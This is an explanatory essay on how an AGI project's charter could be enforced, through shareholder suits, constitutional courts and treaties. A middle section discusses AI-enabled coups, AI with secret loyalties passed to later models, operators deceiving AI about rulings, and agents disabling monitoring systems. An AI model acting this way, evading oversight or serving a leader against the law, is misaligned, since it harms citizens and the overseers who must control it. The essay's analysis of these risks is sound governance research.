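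The Court of Chancery can issue injunctions and has long experience of stopping mergers until shareholders get better information, but it has no comparable experience of telling a laboratory how to train an AI model. If it found that a board had failed to balance the required interests, it might well order the directors to reconsider their decision. They could then reach the same decision after longer discussion and with better records.

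The court refused the MPower plaintiffs' request for a faster schedule, and even dismissing their complaint took almost a year. In that time, a lab could have trained and released several new models.

Shareholders have a stronger claim if a listed company lies to them. Under federal securities law, investors can seek damages when a company misleads them and the share price falls after the truth comes out, and they don't need to own $2 million of stock. If Anthropic told investors it had completed a safety test that it had skipped, and the stock fell when this came out, the company could owe billions. But these suits require a company to be honest, not to follow its mission, so a lab can avoid them by announcing openly that it has decided to take more risk. Gadinis is more hopeful about going public and thinks the pressure to answer investors' questions could be as powerful as Anthropic's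 other safeguards.

### Who may sue in other states?

Many other states follow a model statute for "benefit corporations" that creates a special lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding. A plaintiff can use it to claim that the company has failed to pursue its public benefit or that directors have neglected their duties toward that benefit. The court can order the company to change its conduct but cannot award damages for the failure.

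The company itself may sue, and so may any of its directors, shareholders with 2% of any class of its stock, or an investor with 5% of a parent company. The company's articles or bylaws can also give anyone else the right to sue.

That last option would let an AGI project give the right to sue to a safety institute, a university or a rival lab, even if the organisation owned no shares. The right of individual directors to sue is also valuable, because a director in the minority could go to court instead of resigning. And since the model legislation sets its threshold at 2% of a class of shares, a trust like Anthropic's, which holds the only share of its class, would apparently qualify.

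The model has no $2 million alternative for listed companies, so an ordinary public shareholder of a company as large as Anthropic would need a stake worth billions. Few if any reported decisions have tested it. A company is also unlikely to name a hostile organisation in its articles, and can usually amend them later. Still, an AGI project that wanted outsiders to enforce its charter would find this statute more useful than Delaware's.

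### Why would a shareholder bother?

The main weakness of shareholder enforcement is that breaking the charter often makes shareholders richer. If ignoring a safety commitment raised Anthropic's value by a tenth, or about $150 billion, a shareholder with the minimum $2 million stake would gain $200,000 by doing nothing. A shareholder who sued would risk that gain and would have to find lawyers. Lawyers in shareholder suits often work for a share of the damages, so a case that can win only an injunction is less attractive to them.

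Shareholders who do sue may not want what the charter's drafters wanted. The investors in *Drakes Landing* wanted a better price. A rival AI company could also easily afford to buy $2 million of stock just to sue. The safe harbor would end most such suits early, along with many sincere ones.

A majority of shareholders can also help end the public benefit duty. Delaware used to require a supermajority vote before a company could stop being a PBC, and gave dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them demand a price set by a court for their shares. The legislature repealed both in 2020. By default, the board now proposes the change and a simple majority of the voting stock must approve it.

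Unless Anthropic's certificate sets a higher threshold, the founders' 50.1% of the general vote would be enough for the shareholder majority. They would still need the board's approval. The trust is supposed to choose most of the directors, but Ortutay reports that it directly elects only three of the seven. It nominates a fourth, but that appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders might therefore win a board majority without persuading any of the three directors whom the trust elects alone.

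### xAI gave up its status quietly

Musk's company xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, when Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI was still before a California court. CNBC reported the change only in August 2025.

xAI's change took place under Nevada's statute, not Delaware's, but it shows how little a public benefit duty restrains a company whose controlling owner no longer wants it. xAI was private, its investors had backed Musk rather than a legal form, and no shareholder seems to have fought the change in public. Anthropic could hardly do the same in secret now that it is listed. Its shareholders would learn of the proposal before the vote, and one with enough stock could sue the directors for proposing it. But the directors could invoke the same safe harbor, and they would probably win if they had discussed the change thoroughly.

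### Investors who would lose from a catastrophe

Some shareholders have a selfish reason to enforce a safety charter. A pension fund might have 2% of its money in Anthropic and the rest spread across the economy. If a reckless decision raises Anthropic's value by 10%, the fund gains 0.2%. But if the decision also creates a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys 30% of the fund's other holdings, the expected loss is about 0.3%. On these invented numbers, the fund should want Anthropic to follow its charter, both to avoid the expected loss and because its pensioners would live through the disaster themselves.

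Ordinary company law gives such a fund little help. Cook quotes an earlier Delaware decision, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), in which a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the harm their company did to investors' other holdings. The court rejected this and held that directors must maximise the value of "the specific firm" they serve. A PBC is more promising because the fund can argue that the board ignored the people whom a disaster would affect, without asking the board to protect the fund's other investments.

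The large index funds are nevertheless unlikely to be the first to sue. They charge very low fees, and a fund that paid for a lawsuit would share the benefit with every competitor that held the same stocks. A foundation or charity that cares about AI safety has a better reason to sue. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge to give away most of their wealth by donating shares, many charities could own more than $2 million of the company. Some would be reluctant to sue a donor who might give again. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. That stake would be more than large enough to let the fund sue even if the company were unlisted, but a fund whose managers answered to Anthropic would be unlikely to do so.

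An independent safety organisation could prepare to sue by buying $2 million of Anthropic stock in advance. The money would remain an investment, but a risky one for this purpose. If bad news about safety halved the share price, the organisation would need twice as many shares on the day it sued.

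## Can a constitutional court restrain a project that the state runs or protects?

If a government ran an AGI project, nobody could buy stock in it to sue as a shareholder. The outside enforcer would most likely be a court that can rule that the government has broken the constitution or a statute. Germany and Poland have separate constitutional courts for this purpose. In the United States, any federal judge can make such a ruling, and the Supreme Court is the final court of appeal.

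A court's power to enforce the charter depends partly on the charter's legal form. A president can revoke an executive order at any time, and most executive orders end with a clause denying anyone a right to enforce them in court. A charter enacted by Congress would be much stronger, because a president can't repeal a statute alone. Agency regulations fall in between. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the executive branch as long as it stayed in force.

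### Should a president or a court guard the constitution?

The legal theorists Hans Kelsen and Carl Schmitt argued about who should guard the constitution in the last years of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. *¿Quién debe ser el guardián de la Constitución?* (Vita, 2017) dates the dispute from an essay Kelsen published in France in 1928. Schmitt answered with articles in 1929 and a book in 1931, and Kelsen replied to the book the same year. Kelsen had a personal interest in the question, since he had helped design Austria's constitutional court and sat on it as a judge.

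Schmitt thought a judge's proper job was to apply a clear rule to established facts, but constitutions are seldom that clear. When people disagree about what a constitution means, somebody has to decide, and Schmitt regarded that decision as political. He thought judges who made it would become unelected politicians. He wanted the president of the Reich to guard the constitution instead, because the president was elected by the whole people, stood above the quarrelling parties in parliament, and held emergency powers.

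Kelsen replied that every judge makes choices, even in a dispute over a contract, so constitutional cases differ from ordinary ones only in degree. In the essays collected in *Wer soll der Hüter der Verfassung sein?* (2019), he defends a central court with the power to review parliament's laws as part of a pluralist democracy. He also thought the president, Schmitt's choice, was the worst possible guardian. A constitution exists largely to limit those who govern, so a president who guarded it would often be judging his own conduct.

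Kelsen's second point seems decisive for an AGI project that a president controls, but Schmitt's worry about judges also applies. A charter that requires a project to be "safe" or to "benefit humanity" gives a judge almost no standard to apply, and a judge who stopped a training run on that basis would be making national policy. A judge could much more easily apply a charter that required a pause whenever a model escapes from a test environment.

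Kelsen's argument still leaves open why a president would obey the court. Alexander Hamilton had raised this difficulty in *Federalist 78* (1788), an essay urging Americans to ratify their constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature controls the purse, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". Hamilton meant to reassure readers that courts were not dangerous, but the same weakness is worrying in a court that is supposed to guard the constitution.

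### Why do governments obey courts?

Rulers may obey a constitutional court because they fear what their citizens would do together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models this. In its simplest version, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can survive resistance from either one but not from both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ruler seizes property worth 6 from the first group and that each group loses 1 by resisting. The first group ends up 5 better off by resisting if the second joins in, but loses another 1 if it resists alone.

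The second group has lost nothing, so it would save 1 by staying at home. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be the next victim and believes the first group would return the favour. The ruler can also offer the second group a share of the 6 to stay at home. And the groups may honestly disagree about whether the ruler has done anything wrong.

A constitution helps because it specifies in advance which acts everyone should resist. If each group expects the others to resist those acts, the ruler does better by avoiding them. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, since they hold without anyone above the ruler to enforce them. A court's ruling can do the same in a single dispute by showing everyone at once that the government has exceeded its limits. It can also coordinate officials. A general who refuses an order takes a much smaller risk if other generals have read the same judgment.

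In *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), a study of the Federal Constitutional Court, Vanberg argues that a parliamentary majority will ignore or quietly work around a ruling it dislikes if the policy is worth more to it than the expected backlash from voters. The expected backlash is the size of the backlash multiplied by the chance that voters notice the evasion. The court therefore needs both public support and a public that can see evasion. If either is entirely absent, the majority has no backlash to fear. Judges know this, and Vanberg finds that public opinion and the visibility of evasion influence their decisions too.

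Only the second condition held in Bavaria in 1995. The court struck down a rule that put a crucifix in every classroom of the state's elementary schools. Within months, Bavaria's parliament passed a law that kept the crucifixes up unless a parent had serious objections. The public could see what parliament was doing, and most Bavarians approved. Sternberg, in a Mannheim dissertation, argues more generally that some courts lack the public support they need to make legislatures comply.

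### A court that ruled too late for Prussia

Schmitt argued his side in a real case, as one of the Reich's lawyers. On 20 July 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg used his emergency powers to depose the government of Prussia, the state where about three-fifths of Germans lived, and put Chancellor Franz von Papen in charge of it. Prussia's ministers, led by the Social Democrats, sued rather than use their tens of thousands of police or call a general strike. The case went to the Staatsgerichtshof, the court in Leipzig that heard disputes between the Reich and its states.

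The court refused a temporary order within days and gave its judgment on 25 October. It rejected one of Hindenburg's two justifications, finding that Prussia had not failed in its duties to the Reich. It held that the ministers were still Prussia's government and could represent the state in the Reich's upper chamber. But it accepted the other justification, that Hindenburg could temporarily transfer their administrative powers in order to restore public safety. Papen therefore kept control of Prussia's ministries and police.

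The old Prussian ministers never got back the powers they had lost. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and Hermann Göring took over the Prussian interior ministry, which gave him control of the police. A week later, a new decree removed the powers that the court had left to the old ministers.

The Reich hardly had to disobey, because the judges had already given it what it most needed, control of Prussia's administration. They may have seen that a bolder ruling would fail. In Weingast's terms, the second group was missing, because the Nazis and Communists together held a majority in Prussia's parliament and neither would defend the Prussian ministers. Three months of Papen's control had also made a reversal harder. A court could rule similarly on an AGI project, confirming that a civilian oversight board still exists while leaving the computers with the people who had shut the board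 out.

### A judgment that the Polish government would not print

In December 2015 Poland's new governing party, Law and Justice, passed a law requiring the country's Constitutional Tribunal to seat 13 of its 15 judges for most important cases, to reach a two-thirds majority before striking down a law, and to hear cases in order of arrival. Poland's president had refused to swear in three judges elected by the previous parliament, so the tribunal could assemble only 12 whom it recognised as able to sit.

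Those 12 judges reviewed the law anyway, reasoning that a court can't be bound by the rules whose validity it is testing. On 9 March 2016 they struck it down. Under Poland's constitution, the tribunal's judgments are final, but they take effect only when the prime minister's office publishes them in an official journal. Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government refused to publish this judgment, arguing that the judges had ignored the new procedure and so had produced only an opinion.

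The refusal was highly visible. Protesters projected the judgment's text onto the wall of Szydło's office, and the judges of Poland's Supreme Court resolved that unpublished judgments were still binding. But most of the government's voters did not punish it for refusing. In December 2016 the tribunal president's term ended, and the governing party's choice replaced him. The government printed the judgment in 2018, when it no longer made a difference, with a note saying that the judges had issued it unlawfully.

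The damage continued after Szydło's party lost power. Donald Tusk's government, which took office in December 2023, regards the tribunal as unlawfully composed and from March 2024 also refused to publish its judgments. Tusk's supporters have better legal arguments than Szydło's had. Still, citizens now have to choose a side before they can decide whether a ruling counts, so the tribunal's rulings can no longer coordinate people. Poland also shows that a government can gain a veto if a court's rulings take effect only when the government publishes them. If rulings on an AGI project took effect when a judge read them aloud, the politicians in charge of the project would have to defy them openly.

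### The president who gave the steel mills back

Governments sometimes obey rulings they hate, even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of America's steel mills because the steelworkers were about to strike and he believed soldiers would run short of weapons. The companies sued. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that neither the Constitution nor Congress had given Truman this power. Truman thought the decision was badly wrong but returned the mills at once. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

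Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 steel seizure case, is the best precedent for a court stopping a president from taking over an AI company. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman within eight weeks of the seizure, despite the government's national security arguments. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The companies had clearly suffered an injury, the seizure was public, Congress had declined to authorise anything like it, and Truman was very unpopular. The government had also left the companies' own managers in charge of the mills, so enforcing the ruling did not require removing anyone.

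### How well does the American government obey judges in 2026?

The US government's compliance with court orders has become noticeably worse. In President Trump's first 15 months back in office, judges found that his administration was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits over its policies, about one in eight of those in which a court had blocked an administration action, according to an Associated Press review (Thanawala, 2026, *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*). Legal scholars and former judges could recall only a few violations in the full term of any other recent president.

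A Washington Post analysis from July 2025, cited in Truthout's *Trump White House Refuses to Abide by 1 in 3 Court Orders*, found a higher count of 57 cases out of 165. The Post counted accusations that officials had defied or frustrated a court, while the Associated Press counted judges' findings. Neither figure covers the thousands of petitions from individual immigrants in detention. By April 2026, the legal publication Lawfare had found three hundred of these cases in which orders were broken, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE and immigration judges refuse to comply with habeas orders*. Some violations were serious, such as holding people past the release date a judge had set. Pompilio acknowledges in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* that others were only missed filings.

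Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, defended the administration, telling Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". His claim about winning has some support, since in 15 of the 31 lawsuits a higher court let the policy go ahead, limited the judge's response to the violation, or did both. But a litigant has to obey an order until a higher court lifts it, and officials eventually backed down in only about a third of the cases.

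Judges have had trouble punishing anyone for disobeying their orders. In March 2025 James Boasberg, the chief federal trial judge in Washington, barred the administration from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, but planes took them there anyway. Eighteen months later, lawyers were still arguing about whether he could investigate possible contempt of court. The Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) reports that in April a divided panel of three appeals judges told Boasberg to stop, but that the full court sounded sceptical of the government at a hearing in September.

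Stephanie Gallagher, a judge in Maryland, had got further a few days before that hearing. She held the administration in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker in violation of three orders, and told officials to bring him back (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*). They had already blamed "communication errors" and said they were considering how to put things right.

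The US Marshals enforce contempt orders, and Truthout points out that their director is a presidential appointee. A president can also pardon people convicted of criminal contempt, as Trump did for the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017, but probably can't cancel fines that a judge imposes to force compliance.

So a federal court can still expect obedience most of the time, but it can't count on getting it quickly. Delay matters more for an AGI project than for most policies, because its results can be harder to undo. Officials can fly a deported man home, for example. If a project finishes a forbidden training run during the appeals, a judge can order it to delete the model, but its researchers will remember how they built it, and somebody may have kept a copy.

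### Could anyone bring the case?

A court can restrain a project only if it hears the case, and American federal courts require a plaintiff to have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government spy on foreigners abroad. They often spoke to the kind of people the government was likely to target, and some had paid to travel to meet their contacts in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four because they couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their conversations or that interception was "certainly impending". It also held that money spent to avoid a feared injury did not count as an injury.

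They couldn't prove it because the surveillance was secret. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's programmes, including an order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, had much the same complaint about secret surveillance as the earlier plaintiffs, but it had the leaked order as evidence. In 2015 an appeals court in New York let it sue and held that Congress had never authorised this collection of records.

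A secret AGI project would be even harder to challenge. Someone who fears a catastrophe has to show that it is imminent and that it threatens them in particular. American courts are reluctant to hear complaints that everybody shares, and a breach of a mission to benefit humanity gives everybody the same complaint. German courts are more permissive. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court let young people challenge the country's climate law, holding that a person can be individually affected even if very many others are too. In the United States, the most likely plaintiff is a company whose chips or models the government has seized, like the steelmakers in 1952. An employee dismissed for refusing to break the charter might also be able to sue.

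Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to get the necessary evidence, because the state secrets privilege lets the American government withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of three civilian engineers sued over the crash of a military plane that had been testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. When it became public about half a century later, it described an engine fire and poor maintenance but revealed no secrets about the equipment.

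The state secrets privilege can also protect a private company that works for the state. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men accused a Boeing subsidiary of helping the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, six to five, because it saw no way for the company to defend itself without exposing secrets. Congress can also protect companies. In 2008 it gave phone companies immunity for helping with warrantless surveillance, which ended dozens of lawsuits. An AI company that merged its work with the military's might therefore escape claims that California could otherwise bring.

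Judges who do see the evidence often defer to the military about what it means. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted the Navy to turn off its sonar when whales came near during training exercises. Lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions, relying heavily on senior officers' testimony that the exercises were essential. Officers could easily give similar testimony about an AGI training run, saying that a rival state is months behind and any pause would endanger the country. Few judges would feel able to contradict them, and the officers might be right.

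### What if nobody is left to refuse?

A court relies on people to carry out its orders against a government. An accountant stops a payment, an engineer shuts down a machine, or a commander keeps troops in their barracks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace them with loyal AI systems would not need human cooperation.

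One of their examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre". In October 1973 President Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who had obtained a court order for the White House tapes. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, and the third official in line dismissed Cox. The refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they made it a national scandal, and three days later Nixon agreed to obey the court order. An AI system built to carry out Nixon's instructions would have dismissed Cox without any resignations to cause a scandal.

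Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for AI systems that obey the law, especially in the army, and do not think that AI will be slavishly loyal by default. But they worry that leaders will push for loyal systems and that vague rules will help them. In one of their scenarios, a country in a crisis rushes to buy military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives ahead of all but minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

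An AI system may also be easier to deceive than an official. A clerk who hears on the radio that a judge has blocked a programme will at least ask about it. An AI system may know only what its operators tell it, and they could train it on false claims. It might never learn about the ruling, or its operators might falsely tell it that a higher court had suspended the ruling.

The argument depends on AI that can do nearly everything officials and soldiers do, and on governments using it for those jobs. An army will probably take years to automate most of its work. An AGI project could do so much sooner, since it would automate research and programming first. If it did, a judge who ordered a halt would be addressing a few managers and a very large number of AI agents. The engineers who might have obeyed the judge, resigned or called a journalist would no longer work there.

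### Can AI be built to obey the court?

One reply is to build AI that would refuse illegal orders too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in sensitive government jobs should obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when their superiors tell them otherwise. The paper calls the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when breaking it might get their principal into trouble. An injunction against the principal does little to restrain a henchman, because the henchman will still break the law whenever it expects the principal to escape blame.

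O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal also compensates for a deterrent that courts would lose if AI agents replaced human officials. Human officials can go to prison or pay damages, and fear of this keeps many of them honest. In one example, a prison warden illegally withholds a prisoner's medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but an AI agent is not a "person" under that statute, so the prisoner may have nobody to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test agents before giving them power, and to bar those that don't reliably follow the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical review of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds a precedent in Spain for imposing legal duties on an entity that is not a legal person.

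AI agents built to follow the law would strengthen courts a great deal if they worked. Officials obey judges for mixed reasons, and some can be bribed or frightened. A law-following agent would consistently refuse illegal orders. If such agents did most of a government's work, court judgments would have some of the force that Hamilton thought judges lacked.

But whoever trains the agents has to decide whose reading of the law the agents follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule, assuming that no judge is bribed and no evidence is hidden. They concede that courts are unlikely ever to consider many of the rules that bind the executive branch, and this is probably true of the rules for a secret AGI project. The president's lawyers can also issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. If an agent accepts them, it will obey an illegal order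 as long as a lawyer has first written a memo calling the order legal. If it trusts its own reading instead, it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it throughout the government.

Giving judges the final word creates a different danger, because a single trial judge could then redirect every government AI at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. They also quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, that military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, which works only if the army still has enough of them.

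*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls it essential to verify that AI agents are law-following before entrusting them with government power. In a state-run AGI project, the government that the agents are supposed to restrain would write their instructions, train them and probably choose the testers. Davidson and colleagues warn that a project's leaders could give its AI a secret loyalty and have it pass that loyalty on to the next generation of models. Auditors with weaker AI, or without access to the training data, might not find it. OpenAI's agents could already disable some of the systems meant to monitor them, even though nobody had designed them to deceive an auditor.

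The proposal is still at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and do not try to state a consensus. The most practical protection may be to buy AI from several independent developers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for armies, so that no single company or official shapes all of it. A government could do this for its courts, police and ministries, but not easily inside a single national AGI project, whose purpose would be to build one AI better than anyone else's.

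## Can treaty parties enforce a charter against the state that hosts the project?

A government can often replace its own country's judges or change the law they apply, but it has much less control over other governments. If several countries write an AGI project's charter into a treaty, the host state can't lawfully change the terms alone, and every other party may be able to help enforce them.

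The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, once refused to let states sue to protect people outside their own borders. In 1966 it dismissed a case by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule of what is now Namibia. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the two countries had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the people there. Members of the public face much the same rule when they try to sue a charity.

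### A duty owed to every party

The court was more generous in a case about Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and fled to Senegal when rebels overthrew him. Chadians accused his police of torturing thousands of people. Senegal and Belgium had joined the Convention against Torture, which requires a state with a suspected torturer on its territory to prosecute or extradite him. Senegal had done neither by 2009, when Belgium sued.

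Some of Habré's accusers were Belgian citizens, but the court saw no need to decide whether this gave Belgium a special interest. It held that each party owes these duties to all the others, so any of them can demand that a breach stop. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties". According to the ICJ's press release on the judgment, *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite (Belgium v. Senegal)* (2012), Senegal had to submit the case for prosecution "without further delay" if it did not extradite Habré.

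Senegal obeyed the judgment by setting up a special court with the African Union, and in 2016 that court sentenced Habré to life in prison. But obeying was easy, because Habré had no power left and Senegal's new president, elected a few months before the judgment, was willing to hold the trial.

The Gambia, a West African country, went further in 2019, when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The victims were not Gambian citizens, and Myanmar objected that only an injured state could sue. In July 2022 the court rejected this objection by 15 votes to one. The law firm Fietta explains that the parties' "common interest in compliance" with the Genocide Convention was enough for The Gambia to sue.

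By the same reasoning, New Zealand could complain that the United States had broken an AGI treaty without showing that the breach had harmed New Zealand. This largely solves the problem that defeats private plaintiffs when a mission is meant to benefit everyone, which is that they can't show an injury of their own.

But the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The conventions on torture and genocide each contain a clause that sends disputes to the court, but states can often opt out of such clauses when they join. The United States and China, the most likely hosts of an AGI project, both opted out of the genocide convention's clause. When Yugoslavia sued the United States under that clause over NATO's bombing in 1999, the court removed the case from its list. The court has also held that a duty's importance to the whole world doesn't give it jurisdiction.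 An AGI treaty would therefore need a clause that sends disputes to the court and a ban on opting out of it.

The court is also slow. Hearings on whether Myanmar had committed genocide began in January 2026, more than six years after The Gambia sued. The court ordered emergency measures to protect the Rohingya within about ten weeks, so a treaty party that wanted to stop a training run would have to rely on emergency measures.

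### What may a state do without a court?

A state can also respond to a breach with countermeasures. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as withholding money it owes the other state, done to make that state comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, should be reversible where possible, and must not involve force.

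The commission left open whether states that had suffered no injury could use countermeasures. But it treated every party as injured when one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because each country disarms only on the understanding that the rest will too. A breach of a treaty limiting AGI development would probably count as injuring every party for the same reason.

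A party can also stop performing its side of the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the other parties suspend a treaty by unanimous agreement after a material breach, meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any of the other parties can suspend its own obligations.

Suspending a treaty in response to a breach often defeats the purpose of an AGI charter. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size and the United States carries one out. Britain may then suspend the ban for itself, which frees it to join the race the treaty was meant to prevent. Suspension works better if the partners owe the host something it wants. If the partners also promised the host chips and money in the treaty that limits training, they could withhold those instead of lifting their own limits.

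### Nicaragua won its case

In the early 1980s the United States armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in the ICJ on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, expecting the suit, the American government had announced that the court could no longer hear its disputes with Central American countries. But the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice before ending its consent to the court's jurisdiction, and the court held it to that promise.

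The United States then boycotted the case. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was leaving the court's compulsory jurisdiction, under which a state agrees in advance that others may sue it. The judges continued without American help and learned a good deal from public statements by American officials, testimony from a former CIA analyst, and a manual that the CIA had written for the rebels.

On 27 June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and interfered in its affairs. It ordered the United States to stop and pay compensation. An American reservation kept the judges from applying the UN Charter, so they had to rely on unwritten customary law, which contains similar rules on force. A plaintiff in an AGI case might not have that alternative, because no customary law limits the size of a training run.

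The ruling changed very little. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the Contras two days earlier, and the aid became law that October. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to enforce the judgment, as the UN Charter allows. The United States vetoed one resolution in July and another in October, although 11 of the 15 members voted for each. American citizens living in Nicaragua also asked a court in Washington to stop the aid, and an appeals court ruled against them in 1988. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to the United States, dropped the claim for compensation.

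The mining did stop in the spring of 1984, after the Senate condemned it by 84 votes to 12. Pressure from American politicians ended it within weeks, which the court could not do in two years.

Nicaragua was a poor country suing a superpower, and a group of rich allies would have had more ways to retaliate. But if an American or Chinese project broke the treaty, the host country could still veto enforcement by the Security Council, since both countries are permanent members.

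### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran found a way to keep a Security Council veto from blocking enforcement. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and let in more inspectors, and in return the council lifted its sanctions. If a party reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

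The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, provided the information. Its cameras, seals and frequent visits gave it "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where Iran's nuclear material and equipment were. A gap in that record is hard to repair, because returning inspectors can't count anything that somebody moved out of sight while they were away.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and a year later Iran began exceeding the limits. In February 2021 Iran ended the extra inspections and withheld the cameras' recordings. It removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The agency could still measure the uranium that Iran declared, and in June 2025 it estimated the stock enriched to near weapons grade at about 440 kilograms. But it no longer knew how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran had built.

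The IAEA has little power to punish states. Its board can declare a breach and report it to the Security Council, and on 12 June 2025 it declared Iran in breach. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Britain, France and Germany then used the 2015 nuclear deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions, which returned in late September. Russia and China said the move had no legal force.

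By November 2026, IAEA inspectors knew much less than they had before the bombing. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that they had not returned to any of the bombed sites, that the highly enriched uranium was unaccounted for, and that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but never let anyone inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026).

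The Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Najafi has a point about the past year and a half, especially because Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again in a war that began in February 2026 (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). But Iran was already removing monitoring cameras years before the first bombing.

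The sanctions procedure worked as its drafters intended, but more than a year later it had not brought the inspectors back. One likely reason is that heavy US sanctions on Iran since 2018 had left the UN with little to threaten. Guardians who punish a host while it is still complying, as the United States did, use up leverage they will need after a breach.

### Sixty per cent of the votes

Guardians might learn more, and have more to withhold, if they owned part of the project. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is a precedent. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a worldwide satellite network. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, members contributed capital in return for service, a share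 of the profits and access to the technology.

Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, so the other members together could not outvote it. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% beyond the American votes, which meant persuading at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

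The founders also agreed to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 in exchange for talks later, when they would be stronger. It worked, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. In an AGI project, the host's lead could easily grow instead, which would leave partners who put off the hard questions weaker when they return to them. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up influence.

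Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a strategic technology. It is weaker evidence that partners could restrain such a country, because the United States wanted an international system from the start and never had to choose between its partners and a decisive strategic advantage.

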